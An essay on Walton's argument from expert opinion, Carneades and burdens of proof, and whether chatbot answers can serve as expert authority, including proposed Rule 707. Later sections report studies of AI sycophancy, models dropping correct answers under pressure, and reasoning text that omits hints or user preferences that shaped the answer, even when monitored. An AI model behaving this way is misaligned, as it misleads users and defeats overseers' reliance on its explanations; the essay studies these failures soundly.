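Carneades, a formal model of argument with accompanying software, assigns the burden of proof question by question. Walton helped to develop it with the computer scientist Thomas Gordon. It turns the critical questions into premises, as the earlier proposal did, but gives them different rules. Its entry for expert opinion, which *On a razor's edge* reproduces, works out as follows:

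| Critical question | Treatment in Carneades | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, field, opinion | Ordinary premises: E is an expert in S, A is in S, E asserts A | The argument works only if the audience accepts all three |
| Backup evidence | Assumption: E's assertion rests on evidence | The arguer must supply some evidence, or the argument fails |
| Trustworthiness, consistency | Exceptions: E is unreliable, or A conflicts with what other experts assert | Nothing changes unless the challenger supports the allegation |

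This division comes from what people normally expect of experts. They expect an expert to have evidence, so asking for it is fair and a refusal is damaging. They also presume that experts are honest until something suggests otherwise, so an arguer can answer a bare question about honesty by saying the expert is reliable and leave the challenger to show otherwise. On consistency, Walton argues that an allegation of disagreement has no force until the challenger gives some indication of what the other experts have said.

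*On a razor's edge* does not apply the division throughout. Before giving the Carneades version of the scheme, it states the older rule that asking any of the six questions suspends the argument. It also lists bias, honesty and conscientiousness as sub-questions of expertise, whereas the 2002 paper lists them under trustworthiness, though both cite the same page of Walton's 1997 book. The placement matters in Carneades because a challenger has to bring evidence of bias if it falls under trustworthiness. Under expertise, bias bears on an ordinary premise, so the audience can simply decline to accept that the person is a credible expert.

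The division is also awkward for laypeople. They are best able to raise doubts about an expert's motives, but Carneades requires them to support those doubts with evidence. When they ask for the expert's own evidence, the arguer has to provide it, but laypeople may not be able to judge its quality.

### One evaluation, step by step

Carneades starts from an audience, whose members accept or reject the basic statements, and then works out which conclusions follow. An argument is applicable when its premises hold and no exception defeats it. Each argument also has a weight. Let p be the greatest weight of any applicable argument for a claim, and c the greatest weight of any applicable argument against it. The claim then has to meet one of four standards of proof:

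- **Scintilla of evidence:** there is at least one applicable argument for the claim.
- **Preponderance of the evidence:** in addition, p > c.
- **Clear and convincing evidence:** in addition, p > α and p − c > β.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** in addition, c < γ.

The thresholds α, β and γ depend on what is at stake. A buyer choosing between two cheap vases might accept a preponderance of the evidence, but a museum about to spend seven million dollars should require a stricter standard of proof.

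*On a razor's edge* works through a dispute between two experts, Bob and Bill. The paper doesn't give their arguments numerical weights, so this section assumes that each has a weight of 0.6 and that the standard of proof is preponderance of the evidence.

1. Bob asserts A. The audience accepts that he is an expert, that A is in his field and that he asserted it. Bob has also given his evidence, which answers the backup question before anyone asks it. His argument is applicable, so p is 0.6 and c is 0, and the system accepts A.
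2. Bill, also an expert in the field, asserts that A is false. The audience accepts his premises too, and nobody asks for his evidence, so the assumption that he has some stands. Now p and c are both 0.6. Since p is no longer greater than c, the system stops accepting A, but it does not accept that A is false either.
3. A critic says that Bill is untrustworthy and offers no support. Untrustworthiness is an exception, so the deadlock remains.
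4. The critic shows that Bill has lied in the past. This undercuts Bill's argument, which drops out. c returns to 0, and the system accepts A again.

Bill's lies are not evidence for A, and Bob's argument is no stronger than it was at the start. If the standard were clear and convincing evidence, with α set at 0.7, A would fail even with Bill discounted.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. The example treats Bill's opinion as a rebutter, a separate argument against A. But Carneades lists conflict with other experts as an exception, so the analyst could instead use Bill's disagreement with Bob to undercut Bob's argument directly. Proof that Bill had lied would not obviously remove that exception, because he would still be an expert who disagreed.

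Another limitation is that p is the weight of the strongest argument, so a second expert who agrees with the first does not raise p unless the second argument is stronger. This seems wrong for the Getty statue, where agreement between Herz and Margolis should count for more than either opinion alone. Walton acknowledges that Carneades had no solution to this problem.

Walton's verdict on the statue shows why the standard of proof matters. The arguments for authenticity might have met a preponderance-of-the-evidence standard. But experts know how clever forgers are, and the standard for calling a statue genuine is high. The statue's paperwork was also poor. A letter dated 1952, supposedly from its previous owner, carried a postcode that did not exist until 1972. Walton concludes that the evidence of where the statue had been was so weak that nobody could reasonably meet the standard, even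 before Kastner's experiment weakened the geological case.

### Objections to the schemes and their questions

No one has shown that the list of six is complete, so an argument could pass every question and still fail in a way that Walton did not think of. A list would cover every possible failure if it asked whether the premises are true, whether they support the conclusion and whether anything else counts against the conclusion. But such general questions are little help to someone who cannot think what might be wrong, whereas "Is this person being paid to say so?" gives them something specific to look for.

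Godden and Walton derive the six questions from a general test of good arguments, which requires premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The questions apply this test to the ways appeals to experts typically go wrong. Godden and Walton concede that satisfactory answers to all six do not guarantee a good argument.

Another worry about completeness is that a determined questioner could keep asking sub-questions forever. One proposed answer is that questioning on a point stops when one side cannot meet its burden of proof, and that acceptance is always relative to the information available so far. This gives people a reasonable way to end an argument, but not a way to know whether the list of critical questions has left something out.

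Lumer's more fundamental objection is that the schemes lack an account of why they justify belief. Walton collected common arguments, sorted the good from the bad, apparently by intuition, and abstracted a standard form. But an argument's being common does not show that it leads to the truth. In Lumer's view, a good argument must guarantee that its conclusion is true, close to the truth or at least probably true, and most of Walton's schemes do not. The scheme for appealing to a source who is in a position to know would come much closer if it included the missing premise that such sources are right in the vast majority of cases.

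One reply, given by Walton and Giovanni Sartor in a 2013 paper, justifies the schemes by their purpose, which is to guide reasoners with limited time and knowledge to true beliefs and good choices. Lumer shares that aim but denies that the schemes achieve it. The other reply comes from J. Anthony Blair, whom Godden and Walton quote. He argues that someone who accepts the premises of a good defeasible argument and has no evidence of an exception would be irrational to reject the conclusion, because they would be treating the less plausible view as the more plausible one.

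Blair's reply works only if the premises make the conclusion more plausible. For expert opinion, that depends on how often experts in the field are right about questions of this kind, and the philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that experts in general do little better than chance. Blair therefore needs something like the premise that Lumer says is missing. The scheme does not include it, and none of the six questions covers it directly, although it could be raised under the expertise question. Someone relying on an expert should therefore add Goldman's question about the expert's track record.

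In *How to Disagree About Argument Schemes*, Shecaira (2016) argues that theorists who disagree about schemes often talk past each other because some want to describe how people argue and others want to show how people should argue. Shecaira's example is a Canadian Supreme Court opinion on abortion, which supported a view of the moral status of the foetus by citing L. W. Sumner, a philosophy professor in Toronto. The judge did not mention whether other philosophers disagreed. Shecaira represented this argument as "A says p; A is authoritative on such things; so, p", and colleagues complained that the scheme was too simple. A fuller scheme might have represented a better argument, but it would have misdescribed the one the judge gave.

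This is enough to reject complaints that a scheme is too simple or too elaborate when it was designed for another purpose, but not Lumer's objection, because Walton offers his schemes as standards for judging arguments as well as descriptions of them.

Shecaira also denies that critical questions are part of what a scheme is, since people often argue where nobody can question them, as when a court issues a written judgment. Hernández (2023), in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes*, goes further and argues that tying the two together has harmed research. Readers of a judgment can still use the questions to assess it privately, as Shecaira notes, but they have to find the answers themselves. The rules about burden of proof then only determine what readers should do when they find no answer. If they follow Carneades, they should stop relying on an expert when they have looked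 for the basis of the opinion and found none, but should not dismiss an expert merely because they have failed to rule out dishonesty.

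## Whether an AI system can take the place of the expert

A tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord can take the cost of repainting out of a deposit. The chatbot answers that landlords cannot charge for ordinary wear, and the tenant cites it when telling a flatmate that the landlord can't do that. The tenant is arguing from a source, but the scheme for expert opinion fits only if the chatbot resembles an expert. It might be closer to a witness, a measuring instrument or a survey of what people think, and each comparison would raise different questions for the tenant to ask.

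### Four ways to read "the model says so"

If the model resembles a lawyer, the tenant should ask Walton's six questions, including whether it is competent in housing law and what evidence supports its answer.

Walton has a separate scheme for sources who happen to be in a position to know something, such as a passer-by who gives a visitor directions to the station. Its questions are whether the person is in a position to know, is honest, and really made the claim. The scheme suits an AI system with access to something the reader lacks, such as a database of court decisions. The tenant would then ask what the system had searched. But if the chatbot is only repeating a web page, the page is the source, and the tenant should question that instead.

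Relying on an instrument's reading is an argument from sign, like inferring a bear from its tracks. If the tenant treats the AI's answer as a reading, the tenant would ask how often such answers are true and whether something else could have produced this one. With a language model, the prompt may have produced it. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how to convince one's parents that one needs a new smartphone, and it listed ways to make the case. When they asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it raised the child's age and maturity and the family's finances.

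*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that people trust calculators and clocks because of their design and calibration. People also trust these devices because of their own experience with them. Someone whose coffee machine works only half the time soon stops relying on it. Chatbot users seldom get such clear feedback, so a tenant who treats the model as an instrument has to find its error rate somewhere else.

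The least flattering comparison is with popular opinion. Musi and colleagues argue that language models inherently commit the ad populum fallacy, the mistake of treating an idea as true because it is popular, since they "echo ideas that are sufficiently popular in their training data". On this view, the tenant should ask who holds the opinion and whether people often get the point wrong. Those are good questions about legal folklore, but the argument goes too far as a general account of language models. The model that added 36 and 59 computed the sum, so it did not need to rely on what most people think the answer is. In a specialised field, much of the training text may also come from specialists. Musi and colleagues do not measure how often models repeat popular errors.

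Comparing an AI system to an instrument has the advantage of prompting the reader to ask for its error rate. But unlike a thermometer, a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and gives reasons for its answers. Expert opinion is therefore the best fit for a general chatbot, provided the reader also asks about its error rate. A program that only looks for pneumonia on chest scans is closer to an instrument.

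### Knowing and having the power to command

"Authority" can mean superior knowledge or the power to make binding decisions. *Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy* (2014) calls these epistemic and administrative authority. An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than oneself to know the truth in some field, such as a doctor who recommends a medicine. The same doctor would exercise administrative authority by revoking an elderly patient's driving licence on medical grounds.

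The paper gives administrative authority its own critical questions, none of which is about whether the ruling is right. They cover whether the person asking comes under the institution, whether the ruling applies to their circumstances, whether they have interpreted it correctly, and whether the person claiming authority really holds the position.

People usually treat rulings as less open to question than opinions, so someone who mistakes an expert's opinion for a ruling may feel they have no right to challenge it. The paper explores whether this confusion explains how appeals to authority become fallacious. It traces the idea to John Locke, who observed that people thought it immodest to question anyone of established dignity.

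A chatbot's answer is not binding by itself, but an institution can make an AI system's output binding. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because a program scored it as suspicious. The office's power to refuse the claim is not evidence that the score is right. The claimant can accept that the refusal stands until an appeal succeeds and still ask how often the program's scores are wrong.

### Whether an authority needs beliefs

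Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two kinds of account. Belief-based accounts, such as Alvin Goldman's, require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Functional accounts, such as Rico Hauswald's, require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge.

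Lange takes the functional view, arguing that some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, so an account that excludes them must be mistaken. Someone with a belief-based view would deny that these systems serve as authorities and say that people rely on them as they rely on calculators.

Testimony raises a similar difficulty. Most philosophers hold that testifying requires an intention to communicate, which is a mental state. Bell's master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), presumes that current AI systems lack such states, though it acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. If they do lack them, then on the usual definitions the chatbot has not testified about the deposit. It also cannot be an authority, since an authority is supposed to inform people through testimony.

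Hauswald responds by redefining epistemic authority so that machines can qualify, and Ori Freiman responds by coining the term "AI-testimony". Bell doubts that new definitions help much in deciding when people should rely on a machine, and proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers. Bell models this approach on the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. A conclusion about human testifiers carries over to a machine if it depends on features the machine shares.

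A practical way for the tenant to use critical questions is to ask whether each one depends on the source being a person. Goldman's question about track records applies to both a solicitor and a program, because a record of accurate answers from either is a reason to expect more of them. The belief-based account still has a point about reasons, since a tenant can check an adviser's reasons against the law but has nothing to check in a bare verdict. But a tenant who only wants to know whether the landlord can deduct the money does not first have to decide whether the chatbot believes its answer.

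Authority also depends on who is asking. Lange uses Christoph Jäger's definition, under which a source is an authority for a particular person in a particular field at a particular time. A chatbot could therefore be an authority on deposits for the tenant but not for a housing lawyer.

### Preemption and the track-record argument

Someone who recognises an authority has to decide what to do with their own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that the authority's word should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them, a view called preemption. The main argument for it is that someone who sometimes overrides an authority with a better track record than their own will be right less often than someone who always defers.

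Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about deposits correctly, the tenant would get 70% right alone, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, both will be right on 63 and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, with the chatbot right on 27 and the tenant on 7. A tenant who always follows the chatbot gets 90 right, while one who sticks to their own view in a random quarter of the disagreements gets 85.

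The tenant's own reasons can still be useful despite this argument, because the chatbot is more likely to be right when the tenant agrees with it. It is right in 63 of the 66 cases where they agree (about 95%) and 27 of the 34 where they disagree (about 79%). A tenant who discards their own opinion will be 90% confident in every case, which is too low when the two agree and too high when they disagree. The difference could decide whether it is worth paying a solicitor. The tenant can also get more than 90 of the 100 cases right by overruling the chatbot only where their own view is more likely to be correct, for example because of a clause in the lease that they never showed the chatbot.

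Lange raises three objections to preemption, all of which philosophers had already made about human authorities:

- An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. An AI system's good record may lead users to assume that it has.
- People may stay loyal to a misguided authority. AI systems can make this worse by shaping what else their users see.
- Someone who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained verdict has nothing left to check it with.

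Lange considers AI systems particularly dangerous here because they lack the hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning that could reveal a failure. That describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubt and write out reasons for the user to check.

### Four conditions for withholding deference

On Lange's alternative, a "total evidence" view, the AI's output is one reason among others. The user should defer to a system that qualifies as an authority unless one of four conditions holds:

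- **Domain mismatch:** The claim lies outside the system's validated domain.
- **Undermined reliability:** Evidence suggests that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These overlap with Walton's six questions only in part:

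| Walton's question | Nearest condition for AI | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | None of the four, but the system must already have shown that it is reliable | Walton asks how credible the source is, without specifying a measured record |
| Field | Domain mismatch | A validated domain may be much narrower than a field such as law |
| Opinion | None | The conditions take it for granted that the user knows what the system said |
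| Trustworthiness | Undermined reliability | The condition covers bias and repeated errors, but does not mention honesty or care |
| Consistency | Conflicting authority | Only a comparably reliable source counts |
| Backup evidence | None | The user can defer without asking what the answer rests on |
| None | Novel evidence | Walton does not ask what the reader knows that the expert does not |

Walton's list and Lange's list each omit something important. The flatmate has only the tenant's summary of the chatbot's answer, so they should ask Walton's opinion question, which has no equivalent in Lange's list. But Walton's list would not prompt the tenant to mention the clause in the lease. Advice about a medicine carries the same risk if the adviser does not know what other drugs the patient takes.

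The two also differ on whether a doubt needs evidence to count against an argument. Under Walton's older rule, merely asking a question suspends the argument. Lange's conditions work more like exceptions in Carneades, because a user who only wonders whether the system is biased should keep deferring to it until evidence of bias turns up. That is reasonable if somebody has already established that the system deserves deference.

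In 2025 Lange thought few systems would easily qualify, since they must show sustained accuracy in their domain, allow continuing checks on their reliability and let users detect when one of the conditions applies. Some medical imaging systems came close. Greater capability alone does not remove this obstacle, because somebody still has to measure the models' accuracy on the questions users ask.

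Despite its name, the rule is rather close to preemption. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and their own opinion carries no weight. The rule does not require the tenant to become less confident after an ordinary disagreement with the chatbot, although the arithmetic supports doing so. It also does not cover which source to believe when two authorities conflict. Bell notes that Hauswald calls the choice between rival AI systems the "subject/2-AI" problem, which closely resembles the layperson's old difficulty in choosing between experts.

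### Authority from displayed reasoning

Lack and colleagues argue that seeing a model reason, as many chatbot users have, leads people to grant AI systems authority that nobody has shown the systems deserve. Few users have seen a validation study.

Lack and colleagues argue that when reasoning text states a first assumption and then revises it, it reads like a person thinking. This makes the system look like something the reader could hand a judgement to. But most people can think and are still poor choices for calculating a drug dose, so the reader must also believe that the system knows better. Lack and colleagues trace this belief partly to marketing and to weak studies claiming that AI outperforms doctors. A reader who holds this belief may take the reasoning as proof of understanding and let it replace their own judgement.

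Lack and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts, and some reported that "the model must know something I don't". They also warn against inferring broad competence from narrow success, since a model that detects pneumonia well may do badly on rarer diseases. They conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons.

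The paper presents no new experiment and concedes that reasoning text does not necessarily increase deference. Its argument fits the results of the experiment on student grades and incomes, in which even plain explanations raised reliance. It fits less well with the results on law-school logic questions, where explanations helped.

Lack and colleagues also say there is no evidence that even faithful explanations lead people to reject wrong answers. The maze studies provide some evidence, because highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes. But participants saw explanations of answers, not a model's reasoning text, so the studies test the argument only indirectly.

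The cases again differ in whether readers can check the reasons for themselves. In another study that Lack and colleagues cite, on diagnosing skin conditions, laypeople given explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Discouraging all requests for reasons would take useful arguments away from readers who can test them. The warning does apply to the tenant who cannot check a legal argument and takes its careful tone as a sign of competence.

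For readers in that position, Lack and colleagues recommend a different kind of evidence. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alex John London, that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work because good clinical studies show that the drugs are effective. Comparable studies could show where an AI system is reliable, even if nobody can explain its individual answers.

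### Rule 702 and the proposed Rule 707

American federal courts already test the reliability of human experts. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show the court that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

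The rule also covers experts who base their conclusions on AI, but it does not clearly cover someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial-recognition program, as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) puts it. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. The proposed rule would cover, for example, an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

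The published version applied the four tests of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* records that this version exempted simple scientific instruments, so the tests would not have applied to a thermometer reading.

Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead, keeping the same four tests. The side offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain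 how the system reliably produced it, though other proof would be enough in exceptional circumstances.

The draft note accompanying the rule lists what a court should usually consider, including:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
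- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and citing, for example, validation studies with a low error rate. None of these checks depends on how convincing the system's explanation sounds. The note also raises the concern that lawyers cannot cross-examine a machine, and suggests that judges tell juries not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

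Rule 707 is still a draft. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to advance it and to consult technology experts in the autumn, partly about whether the rule was needed. The revised version would also need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI.

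Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would treat an AI system more like a witness. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The hearsay rule would generally exclude the same statement if a person had made it to the officer. Bellin proposes extending that rule to statements by AI, so that courts would use its existing framework to decide which ones to admit.

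The committee had considered hearsay a poor fit, because the remedy for it is to cross-examine the speaker. Some exceptions to the hearsay rule also assume a speaker with human motives. For instance, courts may admit a statement that harmed the speaker's interests, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. A court has no comparable reason to believe a chatbot's answer.

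## The six questions applied to an AI answer

A judge can wait for validation studies and question the people who ran them, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually has only a few hours and a search engine. That is enough to answer some of Walton's questions but not others.

Take the owner of a flower shop in Sydney, whose lease has two years left. She wants to leave now, so she gives a chatbot the lease and asks whether she can. It answers yes, for three reasons:

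- Clause 18 lets a tenant leave on three months' notice if the landlord leaves a "serious defect" unrepaired for 60 days.
- The stockroom roof is still leaking four months after she reported it, so the landlord has missed that deadline.
- In a court decision called *Marsh v Delaney*, a judge let another shopkeeper leave because of a similar leak.

All of this is fictional, including the decision. If she leaves and the answer is wrong, she could owe a great deal of rent.

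Her argument follows the scheme for expert opinion: the chatbot is a good source on leases and it says she can leave, so she can leave. Walton wrote his questions about people, so each one needs some rewording before she can apply it to a chatbot.

### Expertise: how often is the system right?

For an AI model, "How credible is E as an expert source?" means how often the model is wrong. Test scores are the usual evidence, and the best models now score very well, though their performance varies more than a single score suggests.

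*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The same five averaged about 86% on a stricter score, which estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

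The gap between models was also wider on the stricter score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%), but by 29.4 points on the stricter score (63.0% against 92.4%).

The shop owner is asking one question once, so the single-try score is closer to her situation. The stricter score matters if she trusts the chatbot because it got her last few questions right. When one of the 12 best models made errors on a group of four variants, it usually made them on only one and got the other three right every time. A run of good answers about her lease is therefore weaker evidence that the next one will be right than it feels.

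Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures are not ordinary error rates. None of the questions is about law, but two of the error patterns could still affect her. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers, so she should paste in the text of her lease instead of a photograph. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. A lease that departs from the standard wording in one place could lead to the same kind of error.

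Scores on legal questions are closer to what she needs, but the answer keys can be wrong too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared legal research tools on unemployment law in all 50 US states. The best tool, STARA, was 83% accurate. When the researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the statutes, they found that many were provisions the US Department of Labor had left out of the answer key. Correcting for these raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

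She can find a general ranking of models in a few minutes, but she is unlikely to find a score for her version of the chatbot on shop leases in New South Wales. She can easily test the chatbot instead by asking it things she can check in the lease, such as the date of the next rent review. Wrong answers would be a good reason to doubt the rest, but right ones would show only that it can find facts in a document, which is easier than working out whether a leaking roof lets a tenant leave.

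If the record is poor, she can no longer rely on the premise that the chatbot is a good source on leases, but that doesn't give her a reason to think she has to stay.

### Field: do the results cover this place and this kind of lease?

An AI model that scores well on legal questions in general may not do as well on questions about Sydney. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from an online advice forum and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to name and summarise an applicable law. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the laws.

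Errors appeared in 45% of the summaries for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some were minor, such as a reference to the wrong subsection. The error rate was highest for Sydney housing problems, at 79%, and most of those errors were major. All 32 answers that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act contained an error, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's national employment law. Curran and colleagues suggest that models make more errors about laws that fewer web pages discuss, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

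The three models date from 2024, and current models probably have lower error rates. The differences between places may last longer, since a small state will always produce less text about its laws than a large country does.

New South Wales has separate laws for shop leases and home rentals, so even an excellent accuracy score on residential tenancies would not show that the chatbot is reliable on the flower shop's lease. The chatbot might also have applied the wrong law, which an accuracy score may not reveal.

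In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 questions about renting a home in New South Wales, and two legal experts assessed the answers. The model reached the expected conclusion 82.3% of the time, but only 58.7% of its responses met the researchers' definition of trustworthy, which also required the right law, evidence that supported the claims, and a sensible decision about whether to answer at all. About a fifth of the responses had a serious failure, such as relying on law from another jurisdiction or another kind of tenancy.

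When the researchers made the system check the jurisdiction, type of tenancy and topic before choosing its evidence, serious failures fell from 20.7% to 15.7%. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 82.3% to 83.0%. With every safeguard in place, 82.3% of responses were trustworthy, but the figure was 75.9% for disputes and ending a tenancy, the lowest of any topic.

The shop owner can check this point without a benchmark by asking the chatbot which Act it relied on, then looking on the state government's website to see whether that Act covers shops. If it relied on the Act for homes, that is an undercutter, because a rule about homes does not support a conclusion about a shop, although clause 18 could still let her leave.

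### Opinion: what exactly did the model assert?

Suppose the chatbot's full answer was that she "may be able to leave if the leak counts as a serious defect". If she tells her landlord that the AI said she can leave, she has left out the "may" and the condition about the defect. She can catch this by asking "What did E assert that implies A?", which only requires rereading the answer.

Hedges are harder to interpret. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the questions they failed in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A hedge may therefore reflect the company's style as much as the difficulty of the question. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in right answers, so the figures can't show whether hedging is a sign of error.

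A hedge is useful when it names something to check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) contrasts two cautious replies to a question about housing. One is a refusal to give legal advice. The other explains that deadlines and remedies depend on the reader's jurisdiction, lease, notice date and forum (the court or tribunal that would hear the case). The shop owner could check each item on that list.

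For an AI, the question also covers whether the model gives the same answer when she rewords her query, a check that would be impractical to repeat many times with a solicitor. Curran and colleagues put every problem to each model ten times. The more often a model repeated the same response word for word, the less likely its summary was to contain an error, with a rank correlation of −0.89. This correlation appears to be based on averages for the ten levels of repetition, so it exaggerates how well repetition predicts whether any single answer is right.

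On difficult science questions, repetition was a much poorer guide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses experiments in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. It was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

*Humanity's First Exam* found that about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Asking the same question several times can expose these errors, but the other half came from questions that the model got wrong every time.

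She should therefore reword the question instead of repeating it, and ask it in a new conversation so that the first answer does not influence the second. The new wording should not assume the conclusion. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* gives the example of asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but the sample bad answer gives a motive for her dissent. "How do I use clause 18 to leave?" has the same fault because it assumes that the clause permits leaving.

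If the second answer is no, her argument can no longer use the premise that the chatbot asserts she can leave, because it has now given both answers. She still does not know which is right. If the second answer is also yes, she has ruled out only the kind of error most likely to change between answers.

### Trustworthiness: is it telling her what she wants to hear?

Walton's question about personal reliability covers bias, honesty and care. A chatbot asked about a flower shop has no financial interest in it, but may be biased towards agreeing with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, which can favour agreeable answers over accurate ones.

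The shop owner's question made it fairly obvious she hoped for a yes. A simple test is to start a new conversation and ask as the landlord, "My tenant wants to leave two years early because of a leak. Does this lease allow it?" The lease and the facts are the same, so the answer should be too. If the chatbot sides with whoever is asking, she has evidence of bias.

Arguing with the chatbot is a worse test. Alnasser and colleagues had 14 models answer questions, then challenged the answers whether or not they were right. Of the 32,340 replies, 85% contained something accommodating, but 65% kept the original claim. A third contained an apology, and most of those still kept the claim. An apology is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed its answer.

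A real change of answer is not much better as evidence. About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that gave way on these questions was usually abandoning a correct answer. The rate also varied widely between models, with GPT-5.2 abandoning its claim in 0.8% of replies and an older, much smaller DeepSeek model in 40%.

Other people's opinions can sway a model too. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added to exam questions a line in which somebody endorsed a particular answer. On law questions, Google's small Gemma 3 12B model was 46% accurate without the line. Accuracy fell to about 31% when a junior law student endorsed a wrong answer, and to about 6% when a senior legal counsel did. The researchers tested mostly small models and read their choices directly instead of letting them write out an answer, so the effect in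 a current chatbot may be much weaker. Even so, the shop owner should not mention that her brother-in-law, a solicitor, thinks she can leave.

Honesty is harder to translate, but we can notice that a model's explanation leaves something out without settling whether the model can lie. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for such omissions in an influential 2023 study by planting hints in prompts. A later experiment also used planted hints, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had influenced them.

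Chatbots that can search a user's email and files have broadened the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle refugees, along with evidence of the user's views. This evidence came either in the user's message or through a tool, as email search results would. It could be a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

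Across the 15 models, answers matched the user's preference roughly half the time. The researchers then checked the reasoning text for any statement that the model was tailoring its answer. For every model, such statements were less common when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the message, and less common when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages.

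These were matters of opinion, and all 15 models had weights that anyone can download, so the rates may not apply to a legal question put to a commercial chatbot. Still, if the chatbot can read the shop owner's email, it may have found a message to her sister about how desperate she is to leave. That could tilt the answer towards yes without appearing in the three reasons or in the reasoning text.

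Readers who see only the final answer learn even less about what influenced it. *Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning text but left them out of the answer they showed the user. They were also less open about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes related work in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as though they were still deciding. Asking the chatbot whether the user's wishes influenced its answer is therefore unlikely to help, because the reply is another explanation of the same kind.

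Care is the most practical of Walton's three concerns. A careful adviser asks for missing facts before answering, such as whether she reported the leak in writing. Liang and colleagues tested whether a system chose correctly between answering, asking for clarification, declining and referring the user elsewhere. The basic system chose correctly 68.3% of the time, and adding an explicit step for that choice, along with fallback responses, raised the figure to 88.7%. If the chatbot said yes without asking her anything, she can ask which facts would change its answer.

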